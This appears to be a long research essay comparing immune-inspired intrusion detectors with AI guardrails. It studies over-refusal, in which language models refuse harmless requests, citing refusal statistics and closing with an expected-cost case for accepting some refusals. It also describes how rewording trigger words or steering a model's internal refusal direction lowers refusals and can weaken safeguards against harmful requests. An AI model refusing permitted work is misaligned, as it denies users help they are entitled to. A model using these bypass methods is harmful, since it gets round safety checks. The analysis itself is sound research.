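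An earlier check by Greensmith, Twycross and Aickelin shows how heavily the algorithm relies on timing. They ran it on 700 breast-tumour records in two classes. It made 57 errors when all the records of one class came before all those of the other, and 349 when the records were in random order. Assigning every record to the larger class would have produced only 240 errors. Signals from neighbouring records help only if neighbours tend to belong to the same class.

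### Two other tests

*An Immune-Inspired Approach to Anomaly Detection* (Twycross and Aickelin, 2009) restored the missing T cells in a simple system called twocell. One type of cell collected system calls and presented them for a period that could depend on processor use. A second type responded when it matched a presented call. Twycross and Aickelin ran twocell on normal activity from a Linux service with a known security flaw, then allowed only the calls that had drawn a response.

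In recordings of two successful attacks, about 76% of the calls came from the attack, and twocell's policy denied 52% of all calls. It therefore denied somewhere between 37% and 70% of the attack calls. A policy that allowed every call seen in normal use denied only 9% of all calls. In recordings of two failed attacks, where 18% and 12% of calls came from the attack, twocell's policy denied 30% and 31%. Even if it denied every attack call, it must also have denied at least 13% of the normal calls in one recording and 20% in the other. Twycross and Aickelin considered the performance at least comparable to other approaches of the time, but a service that loses so many of its normal calls would probably stop working.

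Oates used the dendritic cell algorithm on data from a robot to flag people walking through an office. The best of 25 settings gave 2% false positives and 7% misses, but no setting beat random guessing on misses. The percentages therefore seem to be shares of all the video frames, few of which contained a person. If so, the robot missed most of the frames with a person in them, partly because Oates counted a late alarm as a miss until it sounded.

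### The geometric critique

*Geometrical Insights into the Dendritic Cell Algorithm* (Stibor, Oates and colleagues, 2009) showed that the algorithm's signal processing amounts to a collection of linear classifiers. A linear classifier multiplies each input by a fixed weight, adds the results and compares the total with a cut-off. With two inputs, its boundary is a straight line. The simplified version above has such a boundary, because a cell marks its labels as anomalous when its total danger signal is more than twice its total safe signal. Every cell uses the same weights, so the boundaries are all parallel, and adding cells doesn't make the boundaries more flexible.

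A linear classifier cannot do some simple tasks. Aickelin and Cayzer had suggested treating memory use that is too high or too low as a danger signal. A linear classifier given the amount of memory in use can flag values that are too high or values that are too low, but not both. To flag both, it would need the distance from the usual level as its input instead.

Oates also found that, in rare cases, adding more safe signal makes the overall result more anomalous. This happens because a safe signal counts towards migration as well as normality, so it can push cells that have collected mostly danger past their migration thresholds.

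Oates co-authored the critique but recommended modifying the algorithm rather than rejecting it. Each cell evaluates a period of time instead of a single moment, which filters out brief noise. He suggested keeping this feature and replacing the fixed weights with a classifier that learns from data.

Gu, Feyereisl and colleagues tested this defence in *Quiet in Class* (2013). The group, which included Greensmith and Aickelin, accepted that the classification stage was flawed. They generated 100 artificial data sets, each with two classes that alternated in long blocks, and compared the original dendritic cell algorithm with a linear SVM, used alone and with two kinds of time filter. The SVM alone did worst, and the dendritic cell algorithm was second worst. The SVM outperformed the algorithm when it used a filter modelled on the algorithm's own, whose window varies with signal strength, and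 did best with an ordinary fixed window.

The filtering helped, but a standard method did it better. Long blocks favour any method that averages over time, and the result might differ for brief attacks. The test also didn't use many cells with different time spans or match signals to labels. Still, Gu and colleagues acknowledged a danger that "fixing" the algorithm in this way would "eradicate it entirely".

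### Choosing what counts as danger

Aickelin and Cayzer warned in 2002 that defining a suitable danger signal would be the main challenge, and a trained classifier would not have solved that problem. The algorithm needs no record of self, but a person has to decide which measurements indicate danger and which indicate safety. Greensmith and Aickelin chose their seven signals for the second scan partly by observing what such scans do. One was the average packet size, which falls from the normal 70 to 90 bytes to about 40 during a scan. Another was the number of reset messages, because a scan produces many of them. The detector is therefore partly a signature for port scans, and there is no reason to expect the same signals to reveal a stolen password.

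*PCA 4 DCA* (2010) acknowledges that choosing signals by hand can be criticized as fitting the data to the algorithm. It instead uses principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combinations of measurements that vary most. But a measurement can vary widely without indicating harm. Gu and colleagues assigned their signals by checking which measurements correlated with the correct answers, which requires labelled examples of anomalies, even though anomaly detection was supposed to work without them.

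The signals in the port-scan tests weren't really evidence of damage either. A scan doesn't harm the machine that launches it, and heavy traffic may come from a scan or a large download. "Danger" mostly meant that a few chosen measurements had moved away from their usual values, so the detector was still treating unusual activity as a sign of harm. Kephart's decoy programs had given much better evidence of damage, because a legitimate program had no reason to modify them.

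## Why immune-inspired detection declined, and what that predicts for guardrails

Immune-inspired detectors never came into wide operational use, so the decline was mostly in research interest. Somayaji (2007), in *Immunology, Diversity, and Homeostasis*, reported that work on negative selection had largely moved from computer security to machine learning. Hart and Timmis (2008), in *Application areas of AIS*, reviewed the first decade of applications and found few that stood out as solving a hard real-world problem and few that industry was using in earnest. They noted that a single 2004 conference on evolutionary algorithms had included 38 papers on real-world applications, but acknowledged that the comparison was somewhat unfair because the two fields had not been active for the same length of time.

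Researchers kept publishing on immune-inspired detection, though. Gupta and Dasgupta (2021), in *Negative Selection Algorithm Research and Applications in the Last Decade*, listed 25 notable versions of negative selection from 2012 to 2020. Some of these train on examples of attacks as well as normal data, but the original reason for using the method was that it didn't need attack examples. Widuliński (2023), in *Artificial Immune Systems in Local and Network Cybersecurity*, described researchers as still eager to refine such algorithms. He also reported that limits on file size and high rates of undetectable infections had often held the algorithms back. The first negative-selection program had both problems.

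Two companies took the immune system to market, one with its methods and the other mainly with its vocabulary.

### Sana Security

Hofmeyr's company, Sana Security, dates from October 2000, according to Computerworld's *AVG acquires behavioural detection security company*. By 2003 its software was protecting customer data for the catalogue retailer Smith and Hawken, as MIT Technology Review's *Computer Immunity* (2003) reported. The product, Primary Response, monitored programs' system calls and blocked anything outside the usual pattern, according to Tech Monitor. It therefore derived more from the New Mexico group's work on system calls than from LISYS.

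The trade press was impressed. eWeek's *Sana Uses Medical Concept for Application Security Platform* reported that some customers had as few as two or three false alarms a month. Hofmeyr said that rival products relied on someone who knew enough to recognize attacks, while Sana had "assumed the human won't understand".

Coover and Thomson's *Evaluations of Host-Based Intrusion Prevention Systems (HIPS)* describes a less favorable test from spring 2004. They ran it for the US Federal Aviation Administration while working at MITRE, a non-profit research organization. They installed Primary Response on a computer that ran a web server and an air traffic management tool, and trained it by running the tool repeatedly through five days of recorded data. In its first three days of operation, Primary Response raised 184 alarms, all because one program had opened different weather files.

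Other false alarms came from features that nobody had used during training. Coover and Thomson could not spare the effort to cover every feature, so they adapted to the detector by using only a small set of the software's functions. They also found that the operator had to know the software well enough to tell a new use from an attack, knowledge that Hofmeyr had hoped to do without.

The web server needed no such attention during training because it served only a very simple page. That may reconcile the two accounts, since Sana aimed the product mainly at servers. pH had also caused the fewest problems on a web server.

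Primary Response did no better at detection. In the laboratory, three known attacks succeeded without setting off an alarm. Sana replied that other tests had gone much better, and the only fault anyone could identify was that MITRE had used an old version of the operating system. A rival rule-based product from Cisco blocked two of the same attacks. In the third, it missed the unauthorized login but blocked what the intruder tried next. It also raised 111 warnings when the air-traffic tool started, but they all concerned one risky programming practice, and a single exception removed them.

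The anti-virus company AVG bought Sana in January 2009, as Virus Bulletin's *AVG acquires Sana Security* (2009) reported. AVG planned to add Sana's technology to its paid products to supplement signatures. The technology became part of a component called Identity Protection, according to eWeek's *AVG Enhances Internet Security Business Edition*.

### Darktrace

The British company Darktrace, founded in 2013, used immune language much more freely. Darktrace (2016) called its technology the Enterprise Immune System and announced "digital antibodies" that would let a network defend itself. The company was still using the name in March 2022, according to CIO World Asia's *Darktrace Uplifts Security Teams with Updates to Its Cyber AI Platform* (2022). It has since given its products plain names such as "Network" and "Email", and describes its business as "behavioral security" (Darktrace, 2026).

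Darktrace's method seems to have had little to do with AIS algorithms, even under its old name. The product brief *Enterprise Immune System* describes using unsupervised machine learning to model what is normal for a business, which is general anomaly detection. The method has sold well. Darktrace says it protects nearly 10,000 organizations, and the company now applies the same approach to the behaviour of AI agents.

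Sales don't measure how many false alarms those customers get, or how far they trust the system to act by itself. Dave Palmer, then Darktrace's director of technology, said in The Long and Short's *What cybersecurity can learn from biology* that fewer than 1% of client organizations had opted for any kind of automated response, a hint that few trusted it to act alone. The article is undated, and Darktrace now promotes automatic response heavily, so the share may well have risen.

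Anomaly detection survived in commercial products, at least as one layer among several. The immune-inspired algorithms did not become standard tools, and the best-known company to use the immune name has dropped it.

### Weighing the explanations

Gupta and Dasgupta blame the limited use of early negative selection mainly on the computation needed to generate detectors. That can't be the only reason. System-call detection didn't require generating random detectors, yet Somayaji described its adoption as "lackluster". Elberfeld and Textor had removed the need for exponential computation with string detectors by 2011, but negative selection still didn't come into wide use.

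Competition from simpler methods explains more of the decline. Somayaji conceded that, on a single computer, the 1994 virus detector had no clear advantage over cryptographic checksums. In *Panel*, Somayaji, Locasto and Feyereisl (2007) thought researchers had moved on from negative selection mainly because its special strength is that its detectors work without central control, which most computer defences don't need.

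AIS researchers disagreed about how well their methods performed. Stibor complained that papers on negative selection compared its variants only with each other, not with established statistical methods. Kim and colleagues wrote that immune-inspired systems had in many cases matched or outperformed existing techniques, though they were describing a wide range of applications. Hart and Timmis accepted that the methods worked reasonably well on a narrow range of problems, but thought they added too little to be more than one more option among many.

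None of this explains why network operators were also slow to adopt the competing anomaly detectors. Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson took up that question in *Outside the Closed World* (2010), noting that operators rarely used anomaly detection despite extensive research on it and the success of machine learning in areas such as product recommendation and spam filtering.

They explain that machine learning is good at recognizing things that resemble its training examples, but an anomaly detector has to recognize attacks without having any examples of them. This works only on the assumption that the training data cover everything normal, so that anything else is suspect. This closed-world assumption is false on a real network.

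Sommer and Paxson added several reasons why machine learning is especially hard to apply to network security. A bad book recommendation does a shop almost no harm, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a single missed attack can do serious damage. Normal traffic varies enormously, and good public data for training and testing were scarce. An alarm also indicates only that something is unusual, so the operator still has to work out whether it matters. Somayaji had made the same point three years earlier, writing that it was "not at all clear" what anomalies meant. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still relies on Sommer and Paxson, together with Axelsson's base-rate argument, to explain why such detectors fail in operation.

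Poor testing made it harder to tell which detectors worked. One position debated at the 2007 panel was that biology had attracted researchers who knew little about security and tested their methods on too little data or unsuitable benchmarks. The panellists had deliberately exaggerated their positions, but the KDD experiments support this one.

The problem extends well beyond AIS. In *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Campos (2026) re-examined the near-perfect scores often reported on public data sets. One attack can produce thousands of similar connection records, so dividing the records at random puts near copies of training records in the test set. Campos instead held out whole attacks, or whole days where the data did not identify separate attacks, and found that careless division had often inflated performance. Detectors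 trained on one data set also did poorly even on a closely related one. Campos notes that signature systems such as Snort and Suricata remain common.

The remaining explanation, that researchers borrowed too little biology, may be right, but the evidence so far is against it. Somayaji argued for it, saying that anyone could summarize the ideas behind negative selection in a few sentences, while the immune system's complexity seemed to lie in how it combines signals before acting. But danger theory added more biology, and its influence on computer security was limited, according to the 2007 panel paper. One of the most successful ideas to come out of this work was to randomize how programs arrange their memory, so that an attack built for one machine fails on another. By 2007 this was part of Windows Vista and many versions of Linux. It borrows only the general idea that diversity protects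 a population, and Somayaji himself said the solution was not biological at all.

False alarms and the difficulty of interpreting alarms seem to best explain why operators are reluctant to use anomaly detectors of any kind. Competition from simpler methods best explains why security researchers gave up the immune-inspired ones. Somayaji wrote that by 2007, people in the field generally took biological terms in a new security paper as a sign of poor research, and he thought they were usually right.

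### What guardrails do not inherit

Two of the old problems should not carry over to AI guardrails. The first is the amount of computation needed to generate detectors at random. Developers train a guardrail by adjusting a model's parameters to reduce its errors, so they don't have to generate millions of candidates and discard most of them. Training and running a large classifier can still take a lot of computation, but the amount doesn't grow exponentially with the number of harmless examples.

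Immune-inspired detectors learned from normal data alone, whereas developers usually train guardrails on text that people or other models have labelled as harmful or harmless. This makes the task ordinary classification, which Sommer and Paxson said machine learning does well. Spam filters work in much the same way. A guardrail also typically starts from a pretrained language model, which has learned a great deal about which expressions have similar meanings. LISYS instead relied on 49 bits that its designers had to choose by hand, in the hope that attacks would look different in them.

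These advantages are large enough that the failure of immune-inspired detectors doesn't by itself show that guardrails will fail. But labelled examples cover only the kinds of request somebody thought to collect. A guardrail has to extrapolate to all other requests, and its developer may not know whether it will tend to block harmless ones or allow harmful ones.

In other ways a guardrail's task is harder. LISYS only reported what it found, whereas a guardrail often blocks at once. A guardrail must also handle ordinary language, which gives an attacker endless ways to rephrase a request. In June 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a proof by one of its scientists, Apostol Vassilev, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. The proof doesn't show how to find the prompts that get through, so a guardrail can still make attacks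 difficult.

The following six predictions are inferences. The AIS researchers whose work supports them were writing about computers and networks, not language models.

### Prediction 1: when attacks are rare, most blocks are false

Most of a guardrail's blocks fall on harmless requests when its false positive rate exceeds roughly the base rate of harmful requests multiplied by its detection rate. The prediction is that guardrails in general use don't get their false positive rates below that level. It may not hold for a service under heavy attack. If 10% of requests are harmful, a guardrail that catches 90% of them and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones is right in about 91% of its blocks.

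An operator could test the prediction by having people judge a random sample of the requests a guardrail blocked in ordinary traffic. A test set that is half attacks wouldn't test it. If most of the sampled requests were harmful, even though attacks on the service were rare, the prediction would be wrong for that guardrail.

### Prediction 2: a filter that treats unfamiliarity as a threat blocks new harmless uses

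Kephart objected to this kind of filter in 1994, and MITRE's weather files are a good example of the problem he raised. The program was doing its normal job, but the files were new.

The prediction applies only if a guardrail gives higher scores to requests unlike its training data. Some guardrails may do this because they include an anomaly detector. Others may do it by accident if, for instance, nearly all their training examples in some language or about some branch of chemistry were harmful. The classifier may then learn to treat everything in that language or field as harmful. A guardrail trained on a wide range of harmless examples could avoid this problem.

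A fair test would compare familiar and unfamiliar harmless requests on equally sensitive subjects. Otherwise, a difference in block rates might only reflect that questions about poisons are harder to judge than questions about cooking. It would count against the prediction if a filter that scores unfamiliar input as riskier blocked both groups equally often.

### Prediction 3: false alarms rise when normal use changes faster than the filter relearns it

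Kim and colleagues traced the false alarms of anomaly detectors to changes in legitimate use. Coover and Thomson encountered this problem in practice with Primary Response. Its administrator had to know when a website had gained new directories to put the detector back into learning mode.

Suppose that each month 0.5% of harmless requests shift to a kind the guardrail was not trained on, and that it wrongly blocks 20% of those. After a year without retraining, 6% of harmless requests are of a new kind, which adds 1.2 percentage points to the false positive rate. If the guardrail is retrained every month and the retraining works, the increase never exceeds about 0.1 points.

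New harmless requests will raise an unchanged guardrail's false positive rate only if they resemble what it blocks, and a pretrained model may handle many new topics correctly without any update. The prediction would fail if an operator left a guardrail unchanged, sampled harmless requests every month, and found that the false positive rate stayed flat while the content of those requests clearly changed. The sample has to come from all requests, because one drawn only from complaints would miss users who left without complaining.

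### Prediction 4: with a fixed representation, some harmful inputs cannot be caught without blocking harmless ones

In negative selection, these inputs were the holes. Attackers learned to exploit a similar weakness in system-call detectors. In a mimicry attack, which researchers described in 2002, the intruder uses only sequences of calls that the program also makes in normal use. Somayaji reported that detectors designed to resist mimicry generally caught fewer attacks overall, raised many more false alarms, or both.

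Any filter must treat a harmful input and a harmless one the same way if they have the same representation. A locksmith and a burglar can type the same question about a lock, and no filter that has only the text can tell them apart. More training doesn't help, but information about the user or the rest of the conversation might.

It is unclear how often this happens with modern representations, which separate meanings far better than r-contiguous matching could. The prediction requires some harmful requests to be practically indistinguishable from harmless ones in the information the guardrail uses. Developers would refute it if, using the same information, they could train a classifier to catch attacks disguised as harmless requests without blocking more of the real harmless requests that the attacks imitate. Vassilev's proof shows that some prompt will always get through, but not how many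 more harmless requests a guardrail would have to block to stop a particular one.

### Prediction 5: memory of past attacks stops repeats better than new kinds, and widens blocking unless harmless examples correct it

In the first LISYS test, memory detectors tripled the detection of previously seen patterns but gave no such advantage against attacks that had nothing in common with earlier ones.

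The second half of the prediction is that guardrails will block some harmless requests, because a remembered attack general enough to catch variants will also match some of them. If a guardrail adds a pattern for each new attack and never removes any, its false positive rate can only stay the same or rise. Fifty patterns that each wrongly catch 0.02% of harmless requests, with no overlap, would together block 1% of them. Checking each new pattern against known harmless examples helps only partly, as Kim and Bentley found with their genetic algorithm.

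This matters because NIST recommends continuous updates against newly discovered prompts. Unlike adding patterns to a list, retraining a classifier can also correct old mistakes, so the prediction applies only to updates that contain new attacks but few harmless requests resembling them. Developers could test it by measuring four rates before and after such an update: detection of repeated attacks, detection of new kinds of attack, false positives on ordinary harmless requests, and false positives on harmless requests that resemble attacks. The prediction would be wrong about detection if it improved as much for new kinds of attack as for repeated ones, and wrong about false positives if neither false positive rate rose.

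### Prediction 6: a second signal or a graded response reduces harm more than moving a threshold

A second signal adds information, which moving a threshold can't do. Suppose a guardrail flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones, and an independent check confirms 95% of the true alarms and 10% of the false ones. Blocking only when both agree gives a detection rate of about 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%. Moving the threshold would match this only if it cut false positives tenfold while lowering detection by just five percentage points.

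In 2007, Somayaji recommended using the second signal to decide what an anomaly means. Other designers had already tried this. Kim and colleagues describe a system, ADENOIDS, whose anomaly detector started working only after another component had found clear evidence of an attack, such as a breach of security policy. The system's first responses were mild, such as limiting a program's access to the disk.

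A graded response instead reduces the harm each mistake does. This would have mattered in MITRE's test when an attack on the web server failed, the server recorded the failure in its error log, and Primary Response flagged that write as unexpected. The alarm did point to a real attack, but blocking the server from writing to its log would not have helped.

This prediction has the weakest support of the six. The second signal in LISYS came from a person, and the automatic signals in the dendritic cell algorithm were often unreliable. Kim and colleagues note that Kephart's group published no test results for its decoys. As for graded responses, in 2007 Somayaji knew of no commercial detector that, like pH, slowed down programs that behaved unusually. Hewlett-Packard did sell a related but simpler tool called a virus throttle, which limited how fast a computer could make new network connections.

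For the prediction to hold, the second signal has to be largely independent of the first and available before the harm occurs. A second classifier trained on the same examples may repeat the first one's mistakes. A graded response has to hinder attackers while barely inconveniencing harmless users. pH's delays don't transfer directly, because a dangerous answer is just as dangerous if it arrives a minute late. Alternatives could include asking users what they are trying to do, leaving out the riskiest details, or sending the exchange to a human reviewer. The prediction would be refuted if, on the same traffic, a well-chosen threshold led to no more total harm than these measures, counting both successful attacks and harmless users who don't get the help they asked for.

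## 2023 to 2026: over-refusal in language models compared with autoimmunity

Over-refusal is easiest to study in the refusals that developers train into a model, because anyone who can use the model can send it harmless requests and count the refusals. Models hardly ever refuse ordinary requests like those for recipes, so researchers write harmless requests that look harmful, such as the question about killing a frozen process on a Linux machine. They also test the model on harmful requests, because a model that never over-refuses may simply be answering everything.

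### Benchmarks and current refusal rates

The first test suite of this kind, XSTest (2023), has 250 harmless prompts and 200 harmful ones that closely resemble them. When it appeared, GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% of the harmless prompts. Most of those refusals concerned the privacy of fictional characters, a type of prompt that GPT-4 refused 52% of the time. OR-Bench (2024) has 80,000 prompts. A language model wrote harmful requests and rewrote them to be harmless, then several models filtered out any that were still harmful. OR-Bench also includes a hard subset of 1,319 prompts that several strong models had refused.

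For *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) sent prompts from ten public benchmarks to six commercial models in August 2026. A reply counted as a refusal only if two judge models from other companies both labelled it as one. The table gives the share of prompts each model refused.

| Model | XSTest (harmless) | OR-Bench hard subset (harmless) | FalseReject (harmless) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
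|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

These are only the refusals the models wrote themselves. For Opus 5, a separate classifier also stopped 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts and 16.3% of the StrongREJECT prompts.

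These models now rarely refuse the simple trick questions in XSTest, so the test no longer distinguishes between them. They still refuse many of the harder harmless prompts in FalseReject, a newer test.

Some refusals of "harmless" prompts are probably correct, though. In *DDOR* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), three experts judged 150 prompts from the OR-Bench hard subset and 150 from its harmful set. Of the prompts the experts considered harmful, OR-Bench had labelled 28% as safe. The published error rates imply that the experts considered 56 of the 150 hard-subset prompts (37%) harmful. For example, the subset includes a question about making illicit funds look legitimate in financial records.

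Measured refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Zhou and colleagues measured a refusal rate of 52.4% for GPT-5 mini on the hard subset, twice Jordan's figure. They used one small judge model, while Jordan required two judges to agree, which may explain part of the gap.

### Requests from a cyber-defence competition

Most benchmark prompts are invented, but *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 real requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, where American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request therefore came from someone with a legitimate purpose. The three models tested, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Llama 3.3 refused 6.6%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 19.5%.

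The models refused 30.5% of requests that contained a security-sensitive word such as "exploit" or "payload", 2.72 times the 11.2% rate for neutral requests. Campbell and colleagues call the neutral requests semantically equivalent, but they don't report testing the same requests with and without those words, so some of the difference may come from what the students wanted. The percentages imply that only about 120 requests contained any of the words.

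The models refused 43.8% of requests about system hardening (configuring a computer so that it is harder to attack), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, and none of those about reading logs. An attacker could misuse some help with malware, but it is harder to see what an attacker would gain from advice on securing a server.

The models refused 21.8% of students' requests that mentioned authorization, for instance by saying that the student was on the defending team, and 11.6% of requests that didn't. Removing the authorization while keeping the technical content lowered the rate from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence than the word comparison, because the task stayed the same. The highest rate in the study, 50% for requests with both a sensitive word and an authorization, seems to be based on only about ten requests.

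All these rates are probably too high. Campbell and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm unable to". In a sample of 200 replies, the search counted 50% as refusals, while human readers counted 35%. The comparisons between groups are more reliable than the rates, provided the search made similar mistakes in each group.

### Trigger words and phrases

Zhou and colleagues looked for the exact phrase behind each refusal. They adapted delta debugging, a method that programmers use to find which part of an input makes a program fail. Their tool, DDOR, needs only to send prompts to a model and read the replies:

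1. It takes a prompt that the model refuses and cuts it in two.
2. It removes one piece and sends the rest. If the model still refuses, DDOR keeps the shorter version and goes on cutting.
3. If removing any one piece ends the refusal, it tries again with smaller pieces, down to single words.
4. It stops when removing any remaining word would end the refusal.

In one example, DDOR reduced the prompt "How do I kill a python process running in the background?" to the word "kill". The model answered when "terminate" replaced that word.

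A refusal of the fragment alone doesn't prove that the fragment caused the original refusal, because a phrase like "bomb-like prop" sounds worse outside a sentence about a play. Zhou and colleagues therefore had another model reword only the fragment within the original prompt. This ended an average of 86% of refusals on XSTest and 52% on the OR-Bench hard subset across six models.

Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, made a smaller change, replacing one word with a synonym in harmless OR-Bench prompts that a model had refused. Across eight open models, the refusal rate fell by 3 to 28 percentage points. Replacing a word they had identified as unimportant changed the rate by at most 2 points. They also added one alarming word to the end of harmless prompts that one of the models almost never refused. Its refusal rate was 37 points higher than when they added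 a neutral word.

Words that refer to groups of people can have a similar effect. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models, most of them fairly old. Llama 3.1 8B refused 16% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who wrote only that they were proud to be Jewish, on the grounds that a reply might seem discriminatory.

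An alarming word seems to move the whole request closer to the kind that a model refuses, rather than triggering a match on a list of forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict which requests a model would refuse. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier given only the sensitive words and mentions of authorization scored 0.57, while one given a numerical summary of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. In nearly all the refusals in Zhang and colleagues' test, the model treated the added word as part of what the user wanted.

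### Refusal inside the model

A language model converts a prompt into long lists of numbers, which make up its internal state. Zhang and colleagues recorded this state just before the model began to answer. They tested 96 prompts, each with an alarming word added and then with a neutral word of similar length in its place, using 24 such pairs of words. The difference between the two states had much the same direction for most pairs.

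Adding the average difference to the models' internal state made all eight refuse more often, and subtracting it made them refuse less. Adding random differences of the same size changed refusals by no more than 2 points. Many unrelated words therefore affect refusal through the same internal change, which helps explain how one stray word can alter the answer to an otherwise ordinary request.

Researchers disagree about how simple the mechanism behind refusal is. Andy Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that a single direction controls refusal, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) disputes this. Jordan also cites a 2025 finding that models represent refusal separately from how harmful a request is. If that is right, a model could represent a request as harmless and still refuse it.

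### Too few harmless near-misses

Developers commonly train models to refuse by pairing harmful requests with refusals and ordinary requests with answers. Xue, Qi and colleagues point out in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) that harmful requests also contain harmless parts. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video includes the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and training can link both phrases to refusal.

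To test this, they had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request. They then gave these near-misses to a version of Llama 3 that had been altered to refuse very little. Before safety training, the model refused 4% of them. After training on harmful examples alone, it refused all of them, and after training that also gave weight to harmless examples, it refused 71%. When GPT-4o rewrote the near-misses to be less like the original harmful requests, the refusal rate after the second kind of training fell from 71% to 45%.

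Xue and colleagues then compared a general collection of about 22,000 harmless training examples with a set of 248 harmless near-misses.

| Harmless examples in training | OR-Bench hard subset refused | School maths problems refused | Harmful SORRY-Bench requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training | 16.8% | 0% | 85.7% |
| About 22,000 general examples | 99.9% | 95.8% | 1.4% |
| 248 near-misses | 59.2% | 1.0% | 8.0% |

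The near-misses worked much better despite being so few, but the model retrained on them still refused more than half the OR-Bench prompts. It also answered nearly six times as many harmful requests as the model trained on general examples. The loss of safety was greater with reinforcement learning, where the share of harmful requests answered rose from 8% to 25%.

No developer would release the version trained on general examples, because it refused 96% of school maths problems. The models were also small and old, and Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases. The exact rates are therefore weak evidence about current commercial models. The comparison still supports the condition in Prediction 5 that the harmless examples need to resemble the attacks, because a large number of unrelated examples hardly helped.

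### Other repairs and their effect on harmful requests

DDOR's rewording leaves the model unchanged. Zhou and colleagues tried it on Aider, a coding assistant, using 482 harmless software requests designed to provoke refusals. Aider, running on GPT-5 mini, refused 191 of them but answered 121 of those after DDOR reworded them.

According to the paper's abstract, this repair maintains safety on harmful requests. The argument is that a harmful request stays harmful after rewording. But no experiment in the paper tests the repair on requests known to be harmful. If the experts' sample is representative, over a third of the OR-Bench hard subset is harmful, so some of the "repaired" prompts may have been harmful requests that the model had correctly refused.

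Other researchers weaken refusal inside the model while it is running. Zhou and colleagues say one such method reduces over-refusal but also makes the model answer harmful requests. This is unsurprising because many triggers act through a shared internal change.

Two other approaches change how the model is trained. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) describes training that rewards a model for not refusing harmless prompts and for answering them helpfully. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) compares training on refusal statements, on the reasons for refusing, and on both.

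More context can also reduce over-refusal. *AOR-Bench* (2026) tested models that take spoken requests, and one model refused 48.8% of the harmless requests. Average over-refusal fell in every model when the recording came with a written description of the background.

### Autoimmunity or allergy

The reliance on surface wording resembles molecular mimicry, in which part of a microbe looks like one of the body's own proteins and the immune response to the microbe damages the body too. For example, rheumatic fever can follow a streptococcal throat infection and damage the heart valves. Similarly, harmless new requests can share phrases with harmful training requests. In Xue and colleagues' tests, refusals became less common as this resemblance between harmless and harmful requests weakened, as one would expect from the comparison.

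The language models in these studies refuse harmless requests because the requests resemble harmful ones too closely. An over-general anti-virus signature fails in the same way. Most false alarms in LISYS and pH were instead reactions to unfamiliar activity. The over-refusal studies therefore provide little evidence for or against Prediction 2, which concerns unfamiliar requests.

The shortage of near-misses resembles a failure of immune tolerance. Some cells in the thymus make small amounts of proteins that otherwise occur mainly in particular organs, which exposes young T cells to them. People with a defect in AIRE, a gene that controls much of this process, develop autoimmune disease in several organs. Other proteins can't replace the missing ones, just as 22,000 general examples couldn't replace 248 near-misses.

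The mechanisms differ, though, because the thymus deletes individual cells and leaves the others unchanged, while training adjusts parameters that affect every answer. The drawback is similar, however. In negative selection, deleting a detector that matches harmless data can leave a hole in coverage, and Xue and colleagues' model answered more harmful requests after learning to accept harmless ones that resembled them.

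Artificial immune system researchers used "autoimmunity" loosely enough to cover over-refusal, but allergy is a better comparison because a user's request is foreign to the model. Allergies can also depend on resemblance. Many people allergic to birch pollen react to raw apples, which contain a similar protein.

The cyber-defence requests are a partial exception. If an organization counts as the body and its security staff as part of it, a system that refuses to help them secure their own servers is attacking self. But the models in that study could not verify who was asking.

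This may also explain why stating one's authorization didn't help. A T cell's second signal comes from another cell, but a claim of authorization comes from the person making the request, so an attacker can make it too. Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to associate such claims with jailbreaks. Zhang and colleagues also found that adding words about authorization or defence didn't reduce refusals. A second signal for a language model would probably have to come from a source the user can't control, such as the operator's record of who is logged in.

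Allergy is also a better guide to treatment than autoimmunity. Doctors treat many autoimmune diseases by suppressing the immune system, which leaves patients more open to infection. Weakening refusal inside a model has a similar drawback, because it leaves the model more open to harmful requests. Some allergies improve after repeated exposure to small doses of the allergen. Training on near-misses is closer to this treatment, although it did not avoid the drawback entirely.

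### Over-refusal as a chosen threshold

Both medical comparisons assume that something has gone wrong. A developer might instead accept some over-refusal because answering a harmful request could do much more damage than refusing a harmless one. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *M* the cost of answering a harmful request, and *R* the cost of refusing a harmless one. Refusing has the lower expected cost when

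*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, or equivalently *p* > *R* / (*M* + *R*)

If *M* is 99 times *R*, the developer should refuse any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. About 99 in 100 requests just above that threshold would be harmless, and the system would be working as intended when it refused them.

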